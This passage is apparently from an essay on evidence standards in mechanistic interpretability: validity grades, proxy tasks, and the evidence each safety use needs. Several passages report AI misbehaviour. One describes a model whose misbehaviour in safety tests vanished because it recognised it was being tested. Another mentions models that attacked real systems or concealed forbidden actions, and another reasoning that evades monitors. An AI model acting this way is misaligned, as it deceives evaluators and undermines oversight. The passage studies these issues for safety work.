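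Whether a claim is true depends on whether its assumptions hold, not on whether anyone has written them down. Stating them takes about a page and mainly helps other researchers find the weak point sooner. Lin and Liu recognise the danger that authors will copy the same paragraph into every paper. Economists have stated such assumptions for decades and still argue about them, though they can at least see what they disagree about.

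### Grading a claim

Other proposals combine several kinds of evidence into a grade. Mechanistic Validity has five main verdicts, each of which requires everything below it.

| Verdict | What it adds | Example on the site |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, testable claim and at least one measurement | A feature that seems to respond to nouns |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the component does more damage than removing random ones | The name circuit |
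| Mechanistically supported | The component is enough to produce the behaviour and affects it more than other behaviours | The greater-than circuit |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree | Induction heads |
| Validated | Every part has a known function, and a new numerical prediction has come true | Modular addition in a small network |

A claim falls outside this order if it is "underdetermined", meaning rivals fit the evidence about equally well, or "disconfirmed", meaning evidence contradicts it. The weakest kind of evidence limits the grade, so a hundred successful ablations cannot make up for an unreliable measurement. This rule would have kept the claim about induction heads in large models at a low grade, however strong the evidence from small models.

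The grades are open to dispute. The greater-than circuit failed all three statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, so its grade of "mechanistically supported" seems generous. The site's example of a validated claim is about modular addition, but researchers still disagree about how networks do it. The example is also inconsistent with Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types*, which states that no published paper has reached the top verdict. A grade can make uncertain evidence look settled, but the site also names the missing evidence, which is useful.

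*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes letter grades and a program in which a language model checks a written explanation against a list of requirements. This takes little time and few resources, but it checks the write-up instead of the network, so an explanation could include every recommended test and still be wrong. Barez and colleagues recommend judging methods on five qualities, including completeness and stability, but warn that thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that measuring all five may require too many resources for large studies.

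In November 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed that researchers return to the same questions as evidence accumulates instead of completing a checklist once. Researchers would first ask how far a result depends on the way they measured it, and whether neurons, features or circuits are the right things to study. They would then ask whether the network uses the information they have found, what each component does with it, how the components work together, and what stays the same in other conditions. The last answer may change an earlier one. For instance, the region that autoencoder features jointly cover may be a better thing to explain than the individual features, which are less stable.

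The coset explanation left the question of how components work together largely unanswered. However, Hu and colleagues set no threshold for sufficient evidence, so two researchers could follow their advice carefully and still disagree about whether they have enough.

### Usefulness as the test

Nanda and colleagues think researchers should worry less about complete explanations and more about whether their work solves problems. They recommend choosing a "proxy task", an objective task on which success would be evidence of progress towards safe AI. Their main example is their own work on sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 on it, measuring progress by how accurately autoencoders could reproduce a network's activity with few features, and later found it hard to say what the improvements meant. They learned more when they tested a prediction that classifiers built from autoencoder features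 would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's safety tests had fallen to zero, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers auditing the model subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activity, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little about the mechanism behind it.

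This is a strong example, but the useful result still needed a test that could distinguish the proposed explanation from others. The subtraction might have made the model behave badly by disturbing it in some other way, and Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. They also warn that researchers can become too good at a proxy task. A lie detector that recognises only thoughts like "I should lie now" would do well on a test made of such thoughts but miss a more careful liar. The heart drugs in CAST also succeeded at a proxy task by suppressing extra heartbeats.

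Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of full understanding. Gao argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working, which matters because future models will probably be very different from today's. On this view, relying on a fix that nobody understands is like repairing software by toggling settings until the bug disappears.

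Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so there is a lot of measurable progress left to make. As evidence of progress, Gao cites models trained to have few connections. Their circuits use only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as the name task, for which the GPT-2 circuit needed 26 whole attention heads. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because these models were designed to be easy to interpret.

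One reply to Gao was that full understanding is unattainable, because it would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere in the model. A critic of Nanda and colleagues objected that nobody could have foreseen the uses of the most important discoveries. But Gao wants tests that can fail, and Nanda and colleagues accept a risky prediction about an intervention as a proxy task, so they disagree more about how to divide researchers' time than about what counts as evidence. Usefulness seems a good enough test only when a mistake would soon be noticed.

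### How much evidence each use needs

Lee and colleagues link the standard of evidence to the purpose of a claim. Fixing a known fault requires claims that an experiment could refute, detecting a hidden fault requires results that hold up on new inputs, and forecasting requires successful predictions. The table extends this idea to developers' intended uses.

| Use | What has to be true | Reasonable evidence |
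|---|---|---|
| Finding a bug | The explanation points to a place worth checking | One intervention that beats a random control |
| Monitoring a known problem | The signal accompanies the problem in real use | Accuracy on new cases, including attempts to evade the monitor |
| Removing a behaviour | No other mechanism can produce it | Varied prompts and attempts to bring the behaviour back |
| Forecasting behaviour | The mechanism works the same way in the new setting | Predictions recorded in advance for new inputs |
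| Claiming that a model is safe | The audit has missed nothing serious | All of the above, plus planted faults and evidence from outside the network |

An engineer who follows a wrong debugging hint loses an afternoon and learns of the mistake when the repair doesn't fix the bug, whereas a wrong claim that a model is safe may go unnoticed until the model does harm.

Laboratories were putting more effort into practical uses of interpretability in late 2026. Lindsey reported a shift at Anthropic towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team investigates why models have misbehaved, including when they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and works on monitors that read models' internal activity. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI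 found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

An investigation of one incident only has to explain that incident, and developers can test a monitor on known cases. Neither kind of evidence is enough to show that a model has no dangerous tendencies. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot show this either. It proposes a two- to three-year pilot in which outside evaluators would add narrow, reproducible evidence about mechanisms to their reports, and it treats the value of that evidence as a hypothesis to test.

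Planted faults offer a rough way to calculate what a clean audit is worth. Suppose that 20 per cent of models have a serious hidden fault, and that auditors find 90 per cent of planted faults and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing in a new model, the chance that it has a fault falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

But if real faults are harder to find than planted ones, and the auditors would catch only half of the real ones, the chance is 11 per cent. The audit looks the same in both cases, so the developers would need some experience with real faults to know which figure to believe.
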